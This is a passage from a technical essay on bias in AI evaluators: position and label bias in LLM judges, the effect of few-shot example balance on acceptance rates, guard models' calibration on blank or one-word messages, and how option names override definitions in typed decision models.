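Accuracy didn't fall much only because these judges had little accuracy to lose. If their written verdicts had been right on 80% of the pairs that didn't flip, a flip rate of 47.5% would have put accuracy across all pairs at 66%. A forced reading that flips 89.7% of the time can't exceed 55% accuracy, even if every remaining verdict is right. A stronger judge that needed to reason before deciding could therefore lose much more accuracy from a forced reading.

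The forced reading inflates the bias that an auditor is trying to measure, so the auditor might reject a judge that would have been much less biased if allowed to write. Someone using the judge to compare two systems loses little accuracy here if they randomize the order of the answers.

But a user who always puts the same system first can get a badly wrong result. Suppose two systems are equally good, the judge is undecided on 40% of pairs, and the forced reading picks the first answer on all of those. The system placed first then wins that 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, for a total of 70% of the comparisons.

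A panel of judges doesn't solve this problem if its members share a bias. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) analyze panels with a model similar to the one-line model, in which each judge's log-odds depend on the panel's common preference, the judge's own constant bias, and changes such as a swapped order. They warn that judges can agree confidently for the same wrong reason. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons, the majority of a 17-judge panel was wrong on 34% of items, though it's unclear from this figure how many of the errors came from shared bias.

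Larger judges can also have high flip rates. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges had to pick one of two summaries, and their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that guessed at random would flip on 50% of pairs, so a flip rate alone doesn't prove that a judge favors one position.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the test unchanged, as Satla and Nagaraj did. The remaining difference was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These judges explained their decision before giving it.

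All eight typed decision models in the study, which return probabilities without writing any text, had a position bias, and the excess reached 24 points for Tev1. This may be because the models don't write an explanation, but they were also trained differently.

### The balance of a judge's examples

The examples in a judge's prompt can do more harm to its users. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. They took whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher logit as the verdict. The judge's prompt included four solved examples, and they varied how many had the verdict "Yes" while keeping the answers under review the same.

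For comparison, two people labeled 200 answers from each of two datasets without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% and 86% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. In this human reference, 56.5% of the answers from the first dataset, NExT-QA, were accepted. The table shows the judge's results on the same answers, with d′ and c calculated from its errors.

| "Yes" and "No" examples | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with the reference | d′ | c |
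|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 and 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 and 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.84 | −1.12 |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human reference on the first dataset and 19.5 points above it on the second, MSVD-QA. With three "No" examples, the rate stayed within 1.5 points of the reference on both.

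The last row looks like a clear case of label bias. The criterion c shifted a lot while d′ stayed within the range of the other sets, so the judge distinguished good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Changing the threshold should therefore undo most of the effect. The first row shows that a realistic acceptance rate can also be misleading. The judge got 63 of 200 verdicts wrong, but it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

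Agreement with people hardly fell, much as accuracy hardly changed under a forced reading. But here users report the acceptance rate as the video model's accuracy. On the full NExT-QA test set, the video model scored 82.2% with mostly "Yes" examples and between 53.6% and 57.4% with the other sets, though in this larger test the examples may also have changed the model's answers. Someone comparing published scores from two differently prompted judges could mistake such a gap for a real improvement.

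Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect goes only one way because the judge already leans toward accepting answers, so "Yes" examples add to the lean while "No" examples must first overcome it. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human reference did, which is little sign of a lean. They didn't record the logits that could show whether the judge has one.

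The claim also rests on one mostly "Yes" set of examples and one mostly "No" set, which differed in their mix of question types. The choice of examples can matter a lot. When the prompt contained a single example, the video model's score ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which of five examples was used. The upward shift is large enough to take seriously, but one mostly "No" set is weak evidence that "No" examples never push a judge's verdicts down.

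### What a guard model answers when the message is empty

Guard models are biased even when the prompt contains no examples. Liu and colleagues (2024) gave several guard models a message containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The last column below converts the change in output between the two messages into logits.

| Guard model | "Safe", blank message | "Safe", message "unsafe" | Shift of D toward "unsafe" |
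|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 2.9 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 29.4% | 9.5% | 1.4 |

With this one word, three of the six guards tested this way gave "safe" a probability below 50%, and one of those had already done so for the blank message. This is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe". The word moved WildGuard's logits slightly more than the original Llama Guard's, but only Llama Guard changed its verdict, because it started closer to the threshold.

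A blank message is harmless, so a guard's preference for "safe" on one is not necessarily a bias. Contextual calibration removes this preference anyway, which pushes the guard toward "unsafe". On users' requests, the calibration slightly reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for five of the six guards, but widened it from 14.4 to 24.1 points for WildGuard.

Newer guards such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard still express their decision in a verdict token. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found that such guards are often overconfident, and built an alternative called LLaDA-Guard. It puts each label in the input and measures how well that label predicts the message. By Bayes' rule,

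D = log [P(message | "unsafe") / P(message | "safe")] + log [P("unsafe") / P("safe")]

The last term doesn't depend on the message, so it acts like the bias b. LLaDA-Guard sets it to zero and uses only the first term. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. These figures don't measure how strongly the newer guards favor one label, because a guard can be overconfident in both labels.

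### New names for a trained classifier's labels

An experimenter could test a guard for label bias by replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B". This is riskier than with a general chat model, whose training included many kinds of instructions, because a guard's developers train it on many examples that all use the same few labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, describes a guard that outputs labels from a fixed set, each combining a verdict with a type of risk.

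Such training ties the guard's judgment to those words and gives it no practice with "A". If accuracy falls after the labels change, the reason may simply be that the guard wasn't trained on the new labels, so the drop would not show that "unsafe" had biased the old scores. In Wu and colleagues' test, even a prompted model needed 32 examples before it did as well with abstract labels as with "benign" and "illicit". Obviously harmless and obviously dangerous messages could serve as the easy control task.

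Specialized training may also make a guard less responsive to the rest of its prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed to apply whatever rules the prompt contains. For messages that broke a rule, the researchers deleted only that rule from the prompt, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" 36% of the time, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a general model with only a prompt.

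This comparison may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is. The model was worse at finding violations when all the rules were present, so some of its "safe" verdicts may reflect a general tendency not to flag content. *AdaGuard* (2026) shows that developers can also train a guard to handle labels that change. In its setup, each rule has an identifier whose meaning comes only from the policy in the prompt.

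Typed decision models fall between the two kinds, since they have specialized training but take their options from each request. When Sun and colleagues swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" but kept the names, Laya switched to the other definition on 76.9% of questions, compared with 6.5% for "0" and "1". Its AUROC with "yes" and "no" fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so its answers depended mostly on the names. Training seems to have strengthened this tendency. The switch rate averaged 63% for the two pairs of words that Laya had output during training and 47% for three other meaningful pairs, though five pairs are too few to be sure that training caused the difference.

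In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) traced the effect to how the software writes the request. Laya's software puts each option's name in front of its definition. A similar model, VON, receives only the definitions, and its answers don't depend on the names. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, its answers stopped depending on them. When they gave VON names that contradicted the definitions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23%. They didn't change either model's weights, so the bias came from words the models read, not words they had to output.

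Removing the label names lowered Laya's accuracy from 85% to 81% on ordinary classification tasks, where the names carried useful information. On a test of office rules, where only the definitions stated the rule, removing them raised its accuracy from 74% to 89%.

Users can't rely on the model's confidence to catch such mistakes. When names and definitions disagreed, Laya tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, with an AUROC of 0.243. Software that automatically accepts confident decisions would let the wrong ones through. A safer check, which needs no answer key, is to send the same request with different option names and see whether the probabilities change. According to Azizi and colleagues, an audit by Tang and Zheng (2026), *Typed Decision Models*, found that only 1 of 27 papers had tested whether renaming the options changed the decision.

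The choice of replacement labels can matter as much as the decision to replace the originals. On the office rules, Llama-3.1-8B, a prompted model without this specialized training, scored 64% with meaningful names, 51% with "A" and "B", and 75% with "alpha" and "beta". With the letters, it gave the same answer to nearly every question, so comparing the meaningful names with the letters alone would have misleadingly suggested that the meaningful names helped.
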